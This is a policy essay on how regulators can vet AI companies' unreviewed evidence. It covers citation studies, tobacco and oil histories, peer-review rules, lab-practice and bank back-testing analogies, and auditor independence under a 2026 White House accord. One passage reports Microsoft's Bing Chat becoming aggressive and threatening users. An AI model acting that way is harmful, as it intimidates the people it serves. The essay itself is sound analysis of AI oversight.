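Tran and colleagues' findings differ from what Wagner's account would lead us to expect. Businesses sent more comments than any other group, but in comments of equal length they cited less evidence than every group except private individuals. They also cited websites far more often than research. Preprints made up 41.9% of research citations across all commenters, and no type of commenter, businesses included, stood out for citing them once the analysis allowed for differences between individual organisations.

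Businesses' citations of their own research are more suggestive. Of the 117, 75 (64.1%) were to preprints. Universities cite their own research far more often than businesses do, according to Tran and colleagues' figures, although their discussion says businesses do so most. Businesses are unusual in how much of the research they cite from their own staff is unreviewed. Even so, those 75 citations are less than 2% of the 4,451 research citations in the comments. Only 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of self-citations of all kinds.

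The study could easily have missed the documents that matter most here. System cards and company blog posts would probably count as websites, the largest category, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what those websites contain. They also left out supplementary attachments, so a technical report that a company attached but didn't cite would not have been counted. A company can also influence an official without citing anything, by describing what its own engineers have seen, which nobody else is in a position to contradict.

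Comments also can't show what ended up in a rule. Many of the dockets haven't produced a rule yet, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to test. Some of the research they cite on other fields finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but a study of 854 federal rules found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to comments. Most of the rules that seem to draw on industry reports didn't go through the federal comment process. Presidents don't have to invite comments on executive orders, and state legislatures have their own procedures. Anthropic briefed federal agencies on Mythos in private.

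Companies supply most of what anyone knows about unreleased models, internal safeguards and the pace of their own research, so the first premise is true of that evidence. They don't dominate the wider literature that agencies receive in public comments.

### A trend in scholarship, not in government

Tran and colleagues note that their 41.9% is almost the same as a figure from Suh and Byrne (2025), who found that preprint citations rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. According to their abstract, Suh and Byrne studied scholarly literature on AI policy, not AI policy documents, as Tran and colleagues state. The rise is therefore not strong evidence that governments increasingly rely on unreviewed work.

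An earlier paper by Suh and two other colleagues, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), shows how such a figure can arise. They searched an index of academic publications for the words "AI" and "policy" and counted the papers that cited at least one preprint. In the United States, the share of papers that did so rose from 2.8% in 2015 to 50.4% in 2023, then fell to 37.8% in 2024. The researchers state that they didn't study official policy documents.

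Their measure also differs from the one used for public comments. If one of a paper's 50 references is a preprint, Suh and colleagues would count the whole paper as citing preprints, while Tran and colleagues would count one citation in 50. If Suh and Byrne used the earlier paper's method, the close match between 40% and 41.9% is a coincidence. The search may also have returned technical papers unrelated to government, because in machine learning a "policy" is the rule by which a program chooses its actions.

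The growth extends beyond AI. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) finds it across established journals in general, where nearly one article in five cited a preprint at the peak in 2021. Most of these figures measure how much more relaxed academics have become about citing unreviewed work.

### Which way the evidence leans

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the best case for the second premise. It begins with selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from one.

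Some evidence never gets written down. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help the other side in court. A company that follows such advice leaves no record for a regulator to obtain.

The companies are also deeply involved in academic research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Five of its 17 authors, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of several AI companies, had commercial affiliations that the article didn't list. A later note disclosed that such affiliations existed but not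 what they were.

These examples support the second premise but count against the fourth, because NeurIPS papers are peer-reviewed. If industry also influences reviewed research, a regulator who waits for reviewed evidence will still get evidence biased toward industry.

It is easier to show that these reports are slanted than to show which way. People usually suspect companies of playing down danger, and Anthropic's decision to leave a doubt out of its public risk report in August fits that suspicion. But an AI company can also gain by exaggerating. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which may impress investors, and alarm can lead to rules that a large company can afford and a small competitor can't. Anthropic's Firefox test left out the sandbox, which made Mythos look more dangerous than it would have been against an ordinary user's browser.

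That makes the evidence harder to use, though it doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone in either case. If a regulator knew that companies always understated a risk by half, it could double their figures. It can't correct a figure without knowing which way that figure is likely to be wrong. Lawyers tend to trust a statement that harms the person who makes it, but a company's warning about its own model may not harm the company.

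### When a rule inherits the lean

American tobacco regulation is a good example of the third premise. The first federal rule, in 1966, required cigarette packs to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues recount, in the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, that the companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning. The companies' own research had confirmed the harm, but they promoted doubt in public, and the rule's wording reflected that doubt.

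AI rules have a more mixed record. NIST's drafters borrowed from OpenAI's uplift study but asked for larger samples, and the European Code covers manipulation even though OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. In both cases, officials started from industry material and corrected some of its weaknesses. California's SB 53 is closer to the tobacco example, because it makes developers follow thresholds they choose themselves.

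The fact that a rule suits an industry doesn't prove that the industry produced it, as Tran and colleagues note, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. The government might have reached the same view independently or compromised with several groups.

Omissions are probably the more serious way for bias to enter a rule. An official who reads a study of 25 people per group can see that the sample is small, but nobody can see a study that a company decided not to run. Casper and colleagues add that some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a demographic group and then test whether it does. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which ordinary tests can easily miss. If regulators act only on well-measured harms, they will neglect the others, even if every published measurement is honest.

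The third premise is therefore too strong. Officials with the skill and time can remove a bias they can see, but they are much less likely to notice what is missing.

### Tobacco, oil and the demand for proof

Casper and colleagues' main objection to waiting is historical. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by saying the science wasn't settled. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the industry's campaign, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

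Bommasani and colleagues give more detail on both industries. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate, but the first federal warning came 12 years later. In the meantime, tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In the oil industry, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. An engineer later told the institute's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

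The tobacco and climate cases don't quite refute the argument for waiting. Independent researchers had published evidence against smoking by the 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' private ones. A regulator whose only requirement was independent evidence could have acted on tobacco long before 1966. The delay came from people who kept asking for more evidence after that. Both cases also involve dangers that turned out to be real, and a fair comparison would include a few early alarms that turned out to be false.

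Waiting looks worse for AI than for tobacco because doctors could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, while outside researchers can't study an unreleased model, or the inside of a closed one, unless its developer agrees. Anthropic may have had good reasons for refusing the British institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. But if the law had to wait for reviewed evidence, a company could hold up the law by refusing access to reviewers, so a requirement meant to limit the industry's influence would give it something close to a veto.

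Review also takes time, usually six months to two years according to Suh and colleagues. The computation needed for a given capability can fall substantially in that time, so the reviewed result might be sound but out of date.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive from process regulation. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a system, and process rules govern how the developer goes about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

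"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for rules that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Developers might have to register their largest models, report how they assessed the risks, tell the government about serious incidents and let an independent body write its own assessment. Whistleblowers would be protected, and courts could compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. None of these goals depends on first showing that a particular danger is real. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and the United States had met one, by creating a government institute to test models. SB 53 has since added incident reporting and whistleblower protection in California.

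Comparing developers' records in court would partly offset the legal advice against putting dangers in writing, because a developer with no records would look bad beside a competitor that had kept them. This would work only if the law also required the records. Otherwise, a company might still prefer to have nothing that a plaintiff could find.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing on costs. They call the risk of some extra paperwork "practically negligible", but they don't estimate it, and an independent assessment of a large model involves much more than filling in a form. Governments also have to pay. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running a mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. They also note that people often fail to report even when the law requires it,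 as with bad reactions to vaccines.

A process rule can also fall short because the company still writes most of the documents, so the regulator may just end up with more evidence that leans in the same direction. Bommasani and colleagues describe their approach as "trust but verify". They argue that developers should have to disclose what they know, since they know their models best, but that outsiders need the means to confirm it.

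### California's expert report and its critics

Newsom commissioned the California report, published in June 2025, after rejecting a bill partly for lack of evidence, but in it Bommasani and colleagues didn't advise him to wait. They took from the International AI Safety Report the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lead to useless rules and acting late may leave society unprepared. They also counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do enormous damage.

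To show that the danger had grown since the veto, Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on unreviewed industry reports, mainly system cards and similar documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Bommasani and colleagues also had some outside evidence, such as a test on which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists. But much of their case for new safeguards came from companies that those safeguards would bind. A legislature that refused all such evidence would have had less reason to regulate those companies, which is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for reviewed evidence because they think companies are too influential.

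Two dozen named experts reviewed the draft, and more than 60 people and organisations sent comments after it was published in March 2025. Academics, businesses and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the comments. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the objections without saying who made them.

Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco was unfair, because AI companies publish system cards and safety frameworks and invite outsiders to attack their models. They had a point, since AI companies have also warned publicly that their next models might help people commit mass murder, and tobacco companies published no such warnings about their future products. But companies can stop publishing what they publish voluntarily. In its response to the draft, Anthropic noted that not all companies document their safety tests publicly, and it favoured a "light-touch" way of getting them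 to do so.

Others complained that the historical cases mostly showed policy succeeding. The final version has a longer discussion of incentives and three short examples of regulation that worked: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. These don't answer the complaint, which called for examples of rules that did harm or achieved nothing. The pesticide example is still useful because American regulators can register a product conditionally and re-evaluate it as the science improves, so they don't have to choose between approving it permanently and refusing to decide.

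A third group pointed out that outside evaluation of AI was immature, with few agreed standards and poor access to models. Some also doubted that California's government had the technical expertise to regulate AI. Both problems make company reports harder to verify, but they are at least as strong a reason not to wait, since nobody is yet equipped to carry out the reviews and they could take a long time to arrive. Requiring companies to admit outside evaluators would at least give people a reason to develop the necessary skills.

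The draft's history suggests that review doesn't have to take two years. Public comment and revision took three months, and the final version included evidence about models released in the meantime.

### How much checking a rule needs

While regulators wait for reviewed evidence, companies keep releasing models and deciding what is safe from the same unreviewed tests, with the same gaps. A regulator who declines to act on a system card leaves the decision to the company that wrote it. Of the four steps, the second is the best supported, the first and third are partly true, and the fourth doesn't follow even if the other three are entirely true. Those three do imply that someone outside the company should check its evidence before a rule depends on it.

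How much checking the evidence needs depends on what the rule would cost if the evidence turned out to be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $50 billion. A reporting duty that costs developers $10 million a year is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by at least 0.02 percentage points. A ban that costs $2 billion a year would have to lower it by at least four points. A few unreviewed system cards might make the smaller reduction believable, but they couldn't support the larger one. Anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can use this method to justify almost any ban, so the estimate of the damage needs as much checking as the estimate of the probability.

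It also matters whether officials can undo the rule. They can drop a reporting form that proves useless, but a numerical threshold in a statute is harder to remove, as the 10^26 figure shows, and companies will have organised their training runs around it by the time anyone tries. The case for waiting is strongest for a costly prohibition that rests on a single company's measurement and has no date for reconsideration. It is much weaker for most of the AI rules now in force, which mainly require companies to disclose information. Requiring disclosure takes much less evidence to justify than acting on what companies disclose.

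## How regulators could vet industry reports

After a company discloses its evidence, officials still have to decide how far to trust it. American agencies have had instructions on this for two decades, and the European Commission has newer powers. Few of the AI rules that resemble industry reports have been vetted under either.

### What American agencies must already do

In December 2004 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to get "influential" scientific information peer-reviewed before publishing it. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) defines this as information that an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or business decisions. The agency picks reviewers who had no part in the work, checks their financial ties and publishes their names and findings. If an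 assessment could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or is novel or controversial, the agency must also answer the reviewers in writing.

Some of the bulletin's advice would have helped with AI. The bulletin says reviewers should see the work before the agency commits to an approach. They should check that it states its uncertainties and explains what follows from them, but leave officials to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. OMB also warns that public comment is no substitute for peer review, because the people who know most about a subject may not send comments.

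The bulletin doesn't directly cover studies that companies supply, so an agency can read one, share it internally and act on it without having it peer reviewed. The duty to seek review begins when the agency publishes the findings as its own official view. For instance, NIST's draft guide on misuse repeats a claim from an OpenAI system card that leading models often match experts on simpler tasks. If NIST judged that claim influential, it would need to have it reviewed, even though OpenAI made it first.

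President Trump's Executive Order 14303 of May 2025 covers science that agencies use as well as science they publish. *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025) requires federal employees to document uncertainties, including how these carry through any model they rely on. Employees must also weigh each piece of evidence by its quality, taking account of study design, replicability and peer review. The order lists nine features of "Gold Standard Science", including freedom from conflicts of interest. A developer's report on its own product can't have that feature, but employees may still give the report some weight.

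Two clauses could make the order less useful for AI. The first requires agencies to release the data behind influential findings, but only as far as policies on national security and confidential business information allow. That exception probably covers much of what an AI company tells the government. The second bars employees from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" unless the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent. An agency that wanted to guard against a rare catastrophe would have to show that one of these conditions applied.

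The order may not have changed much in practice. White House guidance requires yearly progress reports. According to EPA (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency's first report gave examples of how the agency adheres to the standard. Maryam Zaringhalam, a critic quoted in AIP's science policy news, thinks the agencies' reports counter the idea that agencies need sweeping changes, and argues that the administration has failed to meet its own standard.

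| Instrument | 2004 bulletin | Order 14303 |
|---|---|---|
| A presidential order that sets a number | No | No |
| An agency rule that sets a number | Yes, if it relies on influential scientific findings | Yes |
| NIST guidance | Yes, if NIST judges its findings influential | Yes |
| The NSA's classified benchmark | Exempt where review would interfere with secrecy | Only if the head of the agency chooses |
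| A state law such as SB 53 | No | No |
| A voluntary accord | No | No |

It isn't obvious whether the bulletin applies to presidential orders. It uses a statutory definition of an agency that includes the Executive Office of the President (U.S. Code, 2013). But Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) explains that courts have sometimes read such statutes narrowly for bodies that work closely with the president. In any case, an order that states a number without supporting evidence publishes no scientific finding to review. If the Commerce Department had finished the rule that Order 14110 called for and defended its threshold with a study, the bulletin would probably have applied to that study.

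Neither the bulletin nor Order 14303 gives anyone a right to sue. Both work best for slow agency rulemaking, which AI policymakers have mostly skipped. A bill in Congress would require agencies to put the key evidence behind rules and guidance in a public docket. congress.wiki's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's last progress in February 2026. The bill would document some links between reports and rules that are now only textual, but it wouldn't apply to presidents or state legislatures either.

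### The European panel and the power to amend

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand information and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

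The Commission can also change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object in time. The Act allows changes for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. This process is much easier than in California, where only the legislature can change the threshold. Even so, the Commission hadn't committed to any change by April 2026. Whether the panel has sent any alerts is less clear.

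The panel's other tasks include developing methods for evaluating models. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) suggested that the panel could host a permanent group to keep testing standards up to date. They wanted evaluations to meet four conditions: the result should hold within the test itself, it should carry over to real use, other people should be able to reproduce it, and other institutions should be able to run the test on their own equipment. In their view, Meta's test of its Llama 3 model failed the second condition because it measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but not what the model would do after someone had cheaply removed its safeguards.

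That RAND working paper had itself not completed formal peer review. RAND doesn't sell AI models, so the conflict of interest is smaller than in a company report. But a regulator that adopted the four conditions would still be taking its standards of evidence from an unreviewed document.

### Good laboratory practice

Regulators of drugs and pesticides have long relied on safety studies that manufacturers pay for. They do so under rules called good laboratory practice, which the United States introduced after a fraud.

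In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), began examining records from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois company that did perhaps a third of the country's toxicology testing. He and other investigators found fabricated results and animals recorded as dead and later as alive. Regulators eventually rejected a large share of the company's studies, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of its former officials.

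The FDA issued its rules for laboratory safety studies in 1978. Under these rules, a named study director approves a written protocol that sets out the methods before a study begins. Staff record the raw data as they work and explain any departure from the protocol. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects it while it is running and signs a statement for the final report. The laboratory keeps the raw data for years. Government inspectors can visit, compare the report with the data and disqualify a laboratory that has broken the rules.

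A similar system would suit AI companies' tests. The raw data would be the full transcripts, the exact model version, and the testers' prompts and software. A protocol would have shown whether OpenAI chose total accuracy as the main outcome of its uplift study before or after seeing the results. An inspector who compared Anthropic's staff survey results with the original answers could have found that the company had counted a missing response as a "no".

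AI evaluators don't have test methods as settled as those in toxicology, where, for example, international guidelines call for at least 50 animals of each sex in each group of a cancer study. An inspector could therefore confirm that an AI company had followed its protocol without knowing whether the protocol was any good. The results may also stop applying soon after the test, because the company can retrain its model, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools the following week, whereas a chemical stays the same after a study ends.

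Good laboratory practice rules, which were meant to catch fraud, can also lead regulators to prefer company studies to peer-reviewed ones. When the FDA assessed bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, in 2008, it relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed the rules, although many academic studies had found effects at low doses. The biologist John Peterson Myers and colleagues objected in 2009 that the rules ensure good record-keeping but don't ensure that a study uses a sensitive or up-to-date method. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it treated a properly documented company test as better evidence than an independent test with fewer records.

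### Bank models and back-testing

In the 1990s, large banks had better models of their own trading risks than any regulator did, but a bank that underestimated its risks could hold less capital and earn more. In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, let banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, but penalized those whose forecasts proved inaccurate.

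Each day, the bank estimates its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank later compares the estimate with what happened, and each day with a larger loss counts as an exception. Supervisors set a multiplier based on the number of exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. Under the 1996 rules, the bank's capital requirement for market risk was usually the multiplier times its average value at risk over a ten-day holding period. The last column of the table is for a bank whose average was $100 million.

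| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $300 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $340 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $350 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $365 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $375 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $385 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $400 million |

An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If the days are independent, it will have five or more by chance in about 11% of years, so a bank in the yellow zone may try to persuade its supervisor that the model isn't at fault. Ten or more would happen by chance in fewer than one year in a thousand, and supervisors presume that such a model is wrong. But if losses exceed a model's forecast twice as often as they should, the model will still stay in the green zone in 44% of years.

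Later versions of the rules use a different risk measure and lower multipliers, but they keep the zones. This approach is appealing for AI because the regulator needs only forecasts and results, not an understanding of the company's model, and the company faces a penalty when its forecasts are too optimistic.

AI companies don't produce 250 results a year on whether their models help to cause catastrophes. Nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to test a forecast, because even one would be too many. Banks had the same problem with rare events, despite all their data. They had fitted their models largely to calm years, and in 2008 several large banks had far more than ten exceptions and too little capital.

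A regulator could still back-test smaller claims. Suppose a company had to publish 90% ranges for 20 results that outside testers would later measure, such as a new model's score on a hacking exercise or the share of attacks that its filters would block. If the ranges were right and the results were independent, about two results should fall outside their ranges, and five or more would do so 4% of the time. A company that missed five on the optimistic side might have to apply its strictest safeguards at a lower capability threshold, much as a bank has to hold more capital. Results from one model are unlikely to be independent, since a testing method that misses one ability may miss several, so the regulator would need to allow for a higher chance than 4%. This would test whether a company understands its own models, but not whether the threshold was in the right place.

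### Reporting standards, testing and replication

STREAM, a standard proposed by researchers in August 2025, is among the cheapest tools for checking AI evidence. It lists what a model report should disclose about its dangerous-capability tests, starting with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report should explain what a test measures, how the company ran and graded it, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people perform on the same test, and how the results affected the company's decisions. STREAM was developed in consultation with 23 experts, some from AI companies, and comes with a three-page template.

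A template like this would make companies less likely to leave out an inconvenient detail by accident, and would make deliberate omissions easier for readers to notice. It can't show whether the details are true. STREAM first appeared as a preprint with some input from industry, so a government that wrote it into law should vet it like any other borrowed text.

When a government tests a model itself, the company doesn't choose the tests. Officials learned more from the British AI Security Institute's work on Mythos than they could have from another page of Anthropic's system card. The main weakness is that developers can refuse to give the institute unreleased models. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model under the AI Act and fine a provider that refuses.

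Paid replication would suit experiments on people. Repeating OpenAI's uplift study with a large enough sample would mean paying 160 biologists $800 each for a day's work. The total, $128,000, is about 0.1% of the price of a 10^26 training run by Clark's estimate. Graders, organisers and secure computers would add to this, and an eight-week laboratory trial would cost far more. Access to the model is again a larger obstacle than money, because a replication needs the same version with its safeguards off, and companies soon retire their models. A law could require developers to keep each tested version available to approved researchers for a year or two.

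When a claim is too broad to test with one experiment, such as "this model is safe to deploy", a company can write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. After the Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people, British offshore oil operators were required to write safety cases, and they have had to do so since the 1990s. In adversarial review, a second team is paid to find the weakest step in the argument and argue against it, and someone else decides whether the company has answered the objection.

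The 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows why the review has to be adversarial. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had recently written its safety case, and another company, QinetiQ, had supported the document as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found the document full of errors and concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE but hadn't checked the work properly. AI companies and their reviewers could easily make the same mistake and assume a model is safe because millions of people already use it without obvious trouble.

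### Who picks and pays the auditor

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports.

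The accord creates no legal duties, though it raises the possibility that governments will later write the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The task force that oversees it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

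The companies agreed on dates in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

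The deadline for hiring an auditor awkwardly falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably check. Each company also writes those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets them even if they are too weak. These requirements therefore have the same weakness as SB 53, even though they add an auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that helps to design a company's controls and then judges whether they work. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

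Even a well-qualified auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a random group of plants, they assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. Those under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants they audited cut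 their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the lottery alone mattered. It would also be hard to copy exactly, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a large pool of auditors, while the accord has six companies and few firms that could assess them. A second team can sample the same chimney the next week, but checking an AI audit might take months. Paying auditors from a common fund would still work with six companies. Each could contribute in proportion to its spending on computation, and an outside body could choose the auditors and send a second team to recheck part of their work.

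It is unclear who would run the fund. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have a similar body, but it answers to a federal regulator with the legal power to overrule it. An AI body under a task force without legal powers would be closer to a trade association. If the companies ran it together, they could end up choosing the auditors collectively, which would be only slightly better than each company choosing its own.

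Some evaluators have tried to set conditions for themselves. Dave and colleagues cite the AI Evaluator Forum's proposed minimum conditions, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. Such conditions help most if every evaluator insists on them, because otherwise a company can hire one that doesn't.

### A short procedure

Most of these tools need money, staff or new legal powers. A drafter who is about to borrow a number or definition from an industry report could do something simpler:

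1. Record where it came from and what its authors stood to gain.
2. Carry over the source's caveats, or explain why they no longer apply.
3. Get a second measurement from someone the company doesn't control.
4. Publish the reasoning, including the alternatives that officials rejected.
5. Set a date for review, and decide in advance what happens if nobody acts by then.

The bulletin and Order 14303 already ask agencies to do parts of this. White House staff, a legislative committee or the people negotiating an accord could also follow it without waiting for a new law.

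Suppose the drafters of Order 14110 had followed these steps in October 2023 before adopting the 10^26 threshold. They would first have established where the figure came from, which remains uncertain. If they took it from the white paper, they would have recorded in the note that AI company staff helped write the paper and that it gave the number as an example. They might also have mentioned that no model on sale at the time was thought to have used that much computation, so the threshold placed little burden on developers at first.

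Anderljung and colleagues had suggested two caveats: lowering the threshold over time and setting minimal requirements for open models below it. At the second step, the drafters could have rejected both, but they would have needed to give reasons.

For the third step, officials could have tested models below the threshold, since none above it was known to exist. Giving the same dangerous-capability tests to models trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations would have shown roughly how fast scores rose with computation, and whether newer small models were catching up with older large ones. The results wouldn't have singled out 10^26 as the threshold. The drafters would most likely have fallen back on cost, since only a large developer can spend $100 million on one training run. That is a good reason to exempt small developers from paperwork, but it is little evidence that their models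 are safe, and publishing the rationale would have made this clear.

The fifth step would have done little in Washington, because President Trump revoked the order after 15 months. It might have mattered more in California, where legislators used the same figure in 2025. With a dated note attached to the number, they would have known that it was two years old and that the white paper expected it to fall. They might still have chosen 10^26 to keep the law narrow, but they could also have written a default into SB 53, such as halving the threshold every January unless the legislature votes otherwise. A threshold of 10^26 in January 2026 would then fall to 2.5 × 10^25 by January 2028. This kind of default is safer than an expiry date, because anyone who wanted the threshold gone could let it expire by blocking a vote.

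The procedure might therefore have left the original number unchanged. Its main benefit would have been to require someone to defend an illustrative figure before it became permanent.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and scarce experts

The first, second, fourth and fifth steps take a few days of a drafter's time. The second measurement takes longer, so officials in a hurry could start with written reviews by several individual experts, which OMB notes are usually quicker than a panel. Three specialists could probably assess a single threshold in two weeks. In an emergency, officials could issue the rule first and get the reviews afterwards, as long as they had set a date for them. OMB's bulletin similarly exempts urgent health and safety information from prior review.

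Secrecy is a harder problem, but it rarely justifies skipping review. OMB recommends individual written reviews when early disclosure of a sensitive report could do harm. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the NSA's classified benchmark in this way, and the government could publish their names, the questions it asked them and their overall conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, as they do with METR's account of Anthropic's redacted evidence, but they would not have to rely solely on the agency that wrote the test.

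The shortage of experts may be the tightest limit. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, reviewing each of the accord's six signatories twice a year would take about seven full-time staff. Their salaries would be trivial next to the cost of training a model. But reviewers need skills that AI companies will pay a great deal for, and many people who have them have worked for one of these companies, hope to, or own shares in one.

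OMB accepts that a regulator sometimes can't get the expertise it needs without some conflict of interest. Its bulletin calls for agencies to examine reviewers' investments, employers and consulting work, and to avoid using the same people repeatedly. AI regulators could add a waiting period before reviewers take jobs at companies they have assessed, though each restriction further reduces the small number of qualified reviewers. A government that can do only a few full reviews could wait until companies publish their claims, then choose some at random to check, so that every company has a reason to keep its records in order.
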